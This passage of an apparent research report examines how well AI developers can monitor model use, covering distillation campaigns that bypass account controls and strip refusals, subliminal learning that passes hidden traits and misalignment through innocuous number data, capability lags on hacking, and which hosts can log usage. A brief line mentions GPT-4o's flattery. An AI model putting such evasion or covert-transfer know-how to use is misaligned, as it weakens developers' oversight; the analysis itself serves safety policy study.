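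Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that distillation in China had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Some companies had built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the training material. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model.

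The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

Prominent US developers are also building products on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. These companies mostly make derivatives of weights that the Chinese developers chose to publish, so they don't need fake accounts. But the effect on monitoring is similar, since Alibaba can't observe the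 copies that the companies run themselves.

### Abilities and refusals

The student most reliably learns whatever the teacher demonstrated in its answers. This is why, according to Anthropic, all three campaigns focused on Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding and tool use.

Refusals are less likely to pass to the student. The teacher's input and output filters don't, since they stay on its developer's servers. Trained refusals reach the student only if the training examples include them, and a student's developer who is collecting programming answers has no reason to ask about poisons. If the teacher refuses some requests, the student's developer can delete those examples as useless. Anthropic concludes that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep its safeguards.

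That is probably right about what transfers, but the student can still have safeguards, because its developer can add its own refusals, and many do. Anthropic gave no measurements of how often the accused companies' models comply with dangerous requests. The rate could differ a good deal between companies, and a distilled model might refuse more of these requests than one that a careless developer trained from scratch.

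### Hidden traits

A model can pass some traits to another model through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the design of their experiment and reports a replication of part of it.

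The experimenters give a teacher a trait, for example by writing in its system prompt that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and keep only the replies that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They train a student on these replies, starting from the same model as the teacher. A second student, the control, trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Then they ask both students to name a favourite animal. In the original work, a small version of GPT-4.1 chose the owl about 12% of the time before training on the owl teacher's numbers and more than 60% afterwards. The researchers also transmitted misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful answers, and transmitted traits through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

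To repeat the experiment, van der Weijden and colleagues used three small open-weight models, with 10,000 filtered replies for each trait. They tested preferences for politicians and actors as well as animals. The most striking result came from Qwen2.5-7B, where the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers and the student of a Trump-admiring teacher named him in about 78%. Students of politician-admiring teachers also refused less often. Qwen had declined to name a favourite politician in about 20–25% of answers, and this rate dropped after training on only numbers.

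Inspecting the training data would not have helped much. A simple classifier for distinguishing the biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the same experiments, a teacher's fault did not reliably turn up in its students. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can move further towards a different trait than towards its teacher's.

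Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on a particular training method. Many of these experiments used LoRA, which uses less computation by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, close to its starting rate of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. LoRA therefore doesn't seem to be necessary, but the effect is clearly sensitive to how the model is trained and prompted.

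A rival company usually starts from its own base model, so the experiments that matter most here are those in which teacher and student come from different families. Hidden traits pass between them much more weakly:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that had instructions to love cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student in a few percent.
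- Tang and colleagues counted how often a student beat every control. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and in 14% when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model. Among the successful runs, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points in the first case and 2.5 in the second.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried three animals between OLMo and Qwen in both directions and concluded that no transfer occurred.

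Real distillation uses ordinary language on many subjects rather than lists of numbers, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can cross between different models when the prompts are broad. The amount of data also matters. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher had instructions to identify itself as GPT. The researchers removed every mention of the name from its answers and trained a Gemma student on 100,000 of those answers. GPT became the student's top-ranked answer about its own identity. The same happened with the other four identities tested, and the paper warns against relying on a different base model as a safeguard.

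Anyone who finds a fault in a teacher therefore has to test a rival's student to learn whether it has the same fault. The result is easier to predict when the fault is visible in the teacher's answers. If the teacher kept recommending an insecure way to store passwords, and the rival collected thousands of those answers, the student will very likely recommend it too. It will continue to do so after the developer patches the teacher, because the patch doesn't change the answers the rival has already saved.

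### Who can monitor the student

The teacher model's developer can see the most while its answers are being collected. Anthropic could read what MiniMax asked, see which skills it was after and watch it switch to a newer Claude, which gave some warning of what MiniMax's next model would be good at. Anthropic can ban every account involved, but it can't delete the saved answers, and it has no logs of what people do with the resulting model.

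A team can save a teacher's answers and use them to train one student this year and another next year, even if the teacher's developer has withdrawn the teacher by then. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power are attracted by the chance to reuse the result of one expensive query.

If a developer keeps the student model on its own servers, it has the same powers over the model that Anthropic has over Claude. The student can still be monitored, but by a different company, possibly under another government, and that company may define misuse differently. The teacher's developer has no right to see the logs and usually no way to ask for a fix.

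If the developer of a student model publishes its weights, nobody can monitor all use of the model. DeepSeek's R1 may be an example. US agencies say that DeepSeek trained it partly on answers from American models, and DeepSeek published the weights in January 2025. Neither DeepSeek nor the American companies can see how people use the downloaded copies.

Private student models can be just as hard to monitor. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the military had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train specialised systems. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), distillation suits this purpose because the smaller models can run locally. The institutions that run them can presumably keep records, but OpenAI and Anthropic will not see those records.

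When the teacher is an open-weight model, its developer may not see the copying. Anyone with a few suitable chips can run the teacher privately, collect any number of answers and use the full probabilities. The US agencies list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. If Moonshot ran it on its own machines, OpenAI's servers would have recorded nothing, and the model's licence doesn't forbid distillation.

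Developers of hosted models defend against distillation by looking for repetitive requests across accounts that behave alike, checking customers' identities more strictly and sharing warning signs with one another and with cloud companies. They can also make answers less useful for training. These measures make distillation harder, but the requests often resemble ordinary work, so a strict filter will also catch honest customers. And if altered answers do make the student model worse, its mistakes may harm users whom no developer can warn.

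### How much of rivals' progress comes from distillation

US officials have made the strongest claims. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six companies, the three in Anthropic's February report plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes a milder claim, attributing the companies' rapid advances "in significant part" to capabilities extracted from American models.

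Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Both sides of this argument have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports chip export controls, which look more effective if Chinese progress depends on copying. People close to the Chinese developers naturally prefer to credit the developers' skill.

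The advisory mainly argues that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show how central they are. This is weak reasoning, since a company can collect billions of tokens and gain little from them. The advisory's timeline is also puzzling. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after DeepSeek first released either model. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but distillation for those updates wouldn't explain why the original R1 was so good.

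Benchmark scores also can't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. SCSP reproduces a chart from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The best Chinese model was roughly 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and roughly 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 appeared. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, although the alleged campaigns had continued throughout the year. This is some evidence against distillation being the main cause of the progress, but American laboratories were also improving quickly, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains, and benchmark data can't separate those gains from the effects of copying.

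A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without. Only the accused companies could do this at full scale, and they have no reason to publish the result. Without such a test, the best guess is that distillation helped considerably with particular skills, such as coding and step-by-step reasoning, and saved time and money. It is much less likely to account for most of the progress, because a company must still build a base model strong enough to learn from the answers.

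Distillation does not limit a student model to its teacher's level. After learning from the teacher's answers, the student can improve further through reinforcement learning, where its score depends on solving the task and not on resembling the teacher. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested otherwise in September, saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". The Shanghai researchers had made a related point in 2024, when they warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

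The dispute affects how much a developer can gain by blocking distillation. If rivals depend mainly on distillation, blocking it would keep new abilities inside monitored models for longer. If they rely mostly on their own research, they will reach the same abilities somewhat later without querying Claude or GPT, and the American developers will lose even the warning they now get from their logs.

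## How long does a capability exist only in monitored models?

The capability lag is the time between an ability first appearing in a hosted model and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and eight months, depending on the ability, the tests and how the lag is calculated.

### Counting the months

Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software can score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. They combine each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, then find when hosted models reached the same score as a given open-weight model.

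The lag between hosted and open-weight models can be measured in two ways, which can give very different answers. Suppose the best hosted model scores 100 from 1 January, a better one scores 110 from 1 May, and an open-weight model reaches 100 on 1 July. The lag is six months if measured from when a hosted model first scored 100, but two months if measured from when a hosted model first scored higher than that. The six-month figure is the one that matters for monitoring, because it is how long the capability existed only in hosted models.

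*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to first match a hosted model's score on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days, which runs to 3 December and shows how dated Kimi was by then. The capability had stopped being exclusive to hosted models a month earlier, when Moonshot released the weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

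Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged hosted models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the best hosted model was last statistically level with it.

"Statistically level" was a generous standard. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated every model's score each time, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the hosted one in at least 5% of recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so a gap of two can count as a tie. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

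An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, published in October 2025, put the average gap since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch averaged over score levels instead of days in that estimate, so the later rise to four months is weak evidence that the gap widened. The tie rule also affected the 2025 estimate. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best hosted model when Meta released it in July 2024, whereas Raschka puts it 71 days behind.

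Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models trail hosted models by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can finish. It uses data from METR, an organisation that times skilled people on a range of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for hosted models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

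Extrapolating from past lags can mislead. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend in the lag on one Artificial Analysis index, and it reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The forecast proved wrong, as Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind on 3 December. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all historical models with a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its era. For instance, a test can no longer show how far apart new models are once most of them score near 100%.

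### One model, two to eight months behind

DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April 2026. It reported that the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found V4 Pro about eight months behind.

CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

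P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5, then the newest OpenAI model, got 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds on a typical task.

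The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and its training data may include some of the questions. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

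Eight months may be somewhat high, however. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and its table of results has only one benchmark for abstract reasoning, so that test had a lot of influence. V4 Pro scored 46% on it, against 63% for Opus 4.6. In July CAISI tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, and found it about six months behind overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports no abstract reasoning results, so the drop from eight months to six may partly reflect the change of subjects.

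Private tests are probably a better guide to danger than public ones, because a criminal is unlikely to need the answer to a benchmark question that the model has practised. But an average over mathematics, science and programming is a poor guide to any particular harm, for which the lag on the relevant ability matters most.

### The lag on hacking

Hacking is the dangerous ability that has been measured best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

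According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, a lag of four months. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Overall, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

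CAISI's cyber tests also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, so two governments using largely different tasks found the same four-month lag. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. However, nobody defends its simulated networks, and a model that can break into one might fail against an alert security team.

In joint tests that summer, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest hosted models at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports, however, that Kimi K3 solved some of a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Hosted models had solved their first ones in early 2026, and the best hosted models were still more reliable at recovering from setbacks and completing attacks. An open-weight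 model may therefore match an older hosted model's score some time before it is as useful to an attacker.

By October the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Barry estimates the lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April), but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The 6-7 month estimate is at the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag grew between July and October.

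### A timeline with dates

Suppose that on 1 January a company releases a hosted model that can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computers. Testers missed this ability. After some months, the developer finds the misuse in its logs. Meanwhile, other companies are working on open-weight models, perhaps with the help of distillation, and one of them eventually matches the ability. The warning time is

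warning = capability lag − time until the harm surfaces

| Harm surfaces in the logs | Lag of 2 months (open weights on 1 March) | Lag of 4 months (1 May) | Lag of 7 months (1 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 1 month's warning | 3 months' warning | 6 months' warning |
| 1 April | 1 month late | 1 month's warning | 4 months' warning |
| 1 September | 6 months late | 4 months late | 1 month late |

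With the four-month lag, if the developer finds the misuse on 1 February, it can block the misuse at once, and hospitals have until May to fix their systems before anyone can make the same attack with an unmonitored model. If the developer finds the misuse only on 1 September, amateurs will have had an unmonitored alternative since May. The developer can still ban its own users and tell hospitals what to look for, but anyone it blocks can switch to an unmonitored model.

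All three discovery times are realistic. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days but may have taken months to find the Russian influence group. A harm as hard to spot as rofecoxib's could take years to surface, longer than any lag in the table.

A month's warning also may not give defenders enough time. Adding a filter to a hosted model takes hours, but updating the software in thousands of hospitals takes much longer. Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's developers sometimes publish a fix in the browser's public code before the corrected version reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

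### Harms that people see coming

The timeline is too pessimistic for dangers that people recognise from the start. AISI saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so defenders could use the whole lag instead of waiting for evidence of misuse. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for people with access to the best hosted models.

Mythos Preview's level of capability existed only in monitored models for a short time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached that level, although Epoch's scores put it slightly below. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open-weight in April, and pointed to the lack of visible disaster more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of announcements of critical software flaws followed,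 which people nicknamed "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous. Many of the announcements may be good news, since people usually announce a flaw to get it fixed, but they also show that plenty of serious flaws remained after about six months of preparation.

The argument from monitoring relies on logs to catch the harms that tests miss, but nobody starts preparing for those harms when the capability first appears in a monitored model. A four-month lag before open-weight models catch up can therefore be useful against hacking, which governments test for, but is nearly useless against a harm that nobody has thought of.

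### Abilities that exist before release

The lag would be longer if researchers could count from the day a company first had the capability in its laboratory. Both Raschka and Epoch AI acknowledge that private models may have reached a given level earlier. OpenAI announced results from o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release the model until 16 April 2025. An open-weight model that matched o3 four months after its release would have been almost eight months behind the announcement.

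The additional months help a developer that uses them to test the model or warn others. The developer learns little more from its logs in that time, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. In the timeline above, an earlier private version would move the start of the lag back to, say, September, but the first amateur would still attack a hospital after 1 January. If the open-weight model still arrived on 1 May, the developer would have no more time to notice such attacks.

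A company can similarly keep an open-weight model on its own servers for a time before publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot could have monitored all use of the model for those eleven days, long enough to catch a glaring fault but little else.

### Hardware as a temporary barrier

In the example, the open-weight model released on 1 May might at first need data-centre chips like those CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, and most people would have to rent them.

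Renting is fairly cheap for a small number of attacks. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A criminal gang could easily afford that. Cost is more of an obstacle to large-scale attacks, such as those that run thousands of copies of a model around the clock, but it hardly hinders somebody who wants a few pages of instructions for a weapon.

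Smaller models also catch up quickly. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, needs eight data-centre processors and scored 128 on Epoch AI's general index. About a year later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which runs on one such processor and scored 141. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

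On that estimate, an ability that appears in a hosted model on 1 January and in a large open-weight model on 1 May could be available on a gaming computer by the following January. People who can rent the hardware to run the large model get the ability in May, so the hardware requirement delays only those who can't or won't rent, by perhaps eight more months.

### Weights that improve after publication

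Every estimate so far assumes that a published model's capabilities stay fixed, but people can improve old weights with methods discovered after the release.

The clearest case is reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to do this, in September 2024. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, in the same month. Early in 2025, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere trained the Qwen model further on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took less than half an hour on 16 processors, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics.

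The file Alibaba published in September thus contained most of what was needed for an ability that its tests wouldn't have shown. Tests for dangerous abilities can miss them in the same way. A developer can try to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, but it can only use the methods available at the time, and the weights will already be public when someone finds a better one.

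A thousand examples were enough because Qwen already knew a great deal of mathematics and needed to learn how to use it. They wouldn't teach a model virology if its developer had kept virology out of the training data. Further training of old weights seldom determines how long the lag lasts, since a better open-weight model usually comes out first. DeepSeek had released R1, a stronger reasoning model, shortly before the Stanford result. Further training would matter more if governments or companies tried to halt releases of models above some level of ability. Models below that level would remain on people's disks, and some of them could later cross it with cheap additional training.

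## What share of AI use can model developers observe?

Nobody has measured what share of all AI use model developers can observe. The best figures come from services that pass requests on to many companies' models. On two of these services, open-weight models processed most of the text by autumn 2026, though they accounted for little of the spending on the one with published spending figures. These shares don't show how much use developers can observe, because the developer of an open-weight model often runs it for customers itself and can then keep logs, and the developer of a hosted model can't always see what its customers do.

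### Models, downloads, customers, tokens and money

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway through which its customers' software can send requests to hundreds of AI models. About one in eight of its enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June 2026, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In the same month, open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens and accounted for less than 4% of spending. All three are fair measures, but open-weight use looks much larger or smaller depending on whether one counts customers, tokens or spending.

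The number of open-weight models overstates their share of AI use, because hardly anyone uses most of them. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had more than 2 million public models in 2025, while no developer of hosted models offers more than a few dozen. But according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own figures, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

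Downloads are also a poor measure, because automated software repeats them and most are of very small models. In the same analysis, models with fewer than a billion weights (Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion) accounted for 83% of all downloads. Models with so few weights can sort documents or flag spam, but they can't guide somebody through breaking into a hospital's network, so the argument from monitoring doesn't depend on who monitors them.

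User counts suggest that hosted models are more widely used than open-weight ones. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, whereas Hugging Face had 13 million users in all of 2025. This comparison undercounts people who use open-weight models, since many do so through other companies' products without using Hugging Face themselves. A count of businesses also favours hosted models. Ramp, which handles company spending, found that 6.1% of its customers with any AI spending paid for a platform that serves open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). That figure leaves out businesses that run the models on their own machines.

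Tokens measure how much text a model processes, which is closer to how much work it does. Counting tokens gives a lot of weight to agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by calling other software. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, 22% of requests on the company's gateway in April 2026 ended with such a call, but they accounted for 59% of tokens. A programming agent that rereads a large codebase all night can use more tokens than thousands of people asking for medical advice.

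Measuring AI use by spending gives more weight to expensive models, which are usually the most capable, and no weight to a model that someone runs free on a laptop.

### From a fifth of tokens to most of them

OpenRouter is a service like Vercel's gateway, popular with programmers who want to switch models easily. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used its data on tokens and prices to compare open-weight models with closed models, whose weights are private. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives the study period as May to September 2025.

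The revenue share follows from the token share and the price. If closed models handle a share t of the tokens and cost p times as much per token, then

closed share of spending = pt / (pt + 1 − t)

Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about six times as much as open models on average. With t = 0.8 and p = 6, the formula gives 4.8 / 5, or 96%.

Nagle and Yue were puzzled that people paid so much more for closed models. Open-weight models had about 90% of the closed models' benchmark performance at release and usually caught up within months. Some customers even chose a closed model that was more expensive and scored worse on the benchmarks than an open-weight one. Nagle and Yue suggested switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons, but they couldn't separate these with their data.

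Customers then switched in large numbers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues found in *State of AI* (2025) that open-weight models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face announcement, puts the share at 71.7% in November 2026, up from 26.8% a year earlier. The two figures for late 2025 differ slightly, perhaps because they cover different weeks, but the share has since grown by far more than that difference.

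Much of the growth came from China. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that six of the nine most used models were Chinese and that these six accounted for 111 trillion tokens.

Vercel's gateway went through the same reversal in a few months:

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
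|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Vercel revises its figures for earlier months, and by September it put the open-weight share for April at 13%. The share reached a then-record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share had passed 70%.

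Closed models still accounted for 86% of spending in August, but only 44% of tokens. By the formula above, they cost almost eight times as much per token as open models. Vercel attributes this to customers sending high-volume, low-stakes work to cheap models and paying more for work where a mistake would be serious.

Large companies have adopted open-weight models more slowly. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, found that the open-weight share of tokens on its gateway rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November 2026 (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

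Low prices probably drove some of this growth without displacing any hosted use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold. With tokens at about a sixth of their earlier price, people can afford agents that reread the same material several times. Free offers also increase use. Dataconomy describes free promotions that raised the token count of a MiniMax model, and in early September two of OpenRouter's ten most used models were free versions. The open-weight share of tokens can therefore rise while hosted use also grows.

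### What the routing services leave out

OpenRouter warns against treating its data as representative of the market. Its *LLM Rankings* cover only traffic that passes through the service, so they exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or Google. They also exclude requests that customers keep private. Nagle and Yue's study excluded subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are probably how most people use AI, as well as image generators and models that customers had trained further for their own purposes.

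OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. As Nagle told Eastwood, the point of the service is to let people swap between models, so it attracts people who are more willing to try open-weight ones.

The service was also small, and Nagle and Yue estimated that it had just under 1% of the market in 2025. That figure is rough because they had to choose among three estimates of the market's size, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion a year. If OpenRouter still has 1%, and open-weight models handle 72% of its tokens, the worldwide open-weight share could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.7% without information about the other 99% of the market.

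Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. That is 13 times the 100 trillion tokens in Aubakirova and colleagues' entire study, which drew on about two years of OpenRouter records. Nearly all of Google's total presumably came from its own models on its own servers, where it can keep logs. This suggests OpenRouter's figures understated hosted use.

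China's National Data Administration put the country's use at more than 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025, enough to match the total in the OpenRouter study within four days. The Chinese figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate models run by their developers from models that users run on their own machines. ByteDance runs its chatbot Doubao itself, for example, but many Chinese hospitals and local governments had by then installed DeepSeek's models on their own machines.

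Open-weight models are also heavily used outside the routing services. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a third-party host, announced in autumn 2026 that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day from models customised for its customers. OpenRouter, by comparison, handles 210 trillion a week, or 30 trillion a day. Over a month, Fireworks' customised models alone would process about 1.2 quadrillion tokens, close to the monthly total Google had reported for all its products a year earlier. Google's total has surely grown since, but open-weight models on third-party hosts clearly account for a non-negligible share of AI use.

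Lambert calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise" and attributes the hosts' announcements partly to marketing. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, probably run a lot of open-weight traffic too, but Lambert hasn't seen them break down their usage by type of model. Private use is even harder to measure, and Nagle and Yue consider measuring all of it nearly impossible.

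Hosted models probably still have a large majority of the world's AI users and AI spending. The evidence is no longer strong enough to say confidently whether the same is true of tokens.

### Four places a model can run

Whoever runs a model can log its use, whatever the model's licence. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to the same models on its own servers, where it can record requests just as OpenAI can. Vercel's open-weight shares of tokens and spending for June and July count only four companies that served their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The 36% of tokens in July therefore went to developers who could have logged all of them. Vercel calls its method conservative because it leaves out open-weight models that other companies run.

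Databricks' 30.9% covers requests to models that Databricks hosts itself, including GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. When a bank uses Kimi this way, Databricks can hold the log, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, normally gets nothing. The figure isn't comparable with Vercel's 36% as a measure of lost monitoring, because developers could observe nearly all of the use in Vercel's figure but hardly any of the use in Databricks'.

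Nagle and Yue describe the market in terms of who runs the model, which gives four classes:

| Where the model runs | Example | Who can hold the log | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | ChatGPT, or DeepSeek's models on DeepSeek's servers | The developer | Most use, subject to contracts and privacy rules |
| A cloud company that resells the model | An OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure | The cloud company | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes no content |
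| A third-party host | Llama on Together AI | The host | Nothing, unless the host shares it |
| Private machines | Qwen on a company's own server or a laptop | Whoever runs it, if anyone | Nothing |

A gateway such as OpenRouter or Vercel can sit in front of any of the first three. The gateway keeps its own records, and the company running the model may know only that a request came from the gateway, not which customer sent it.

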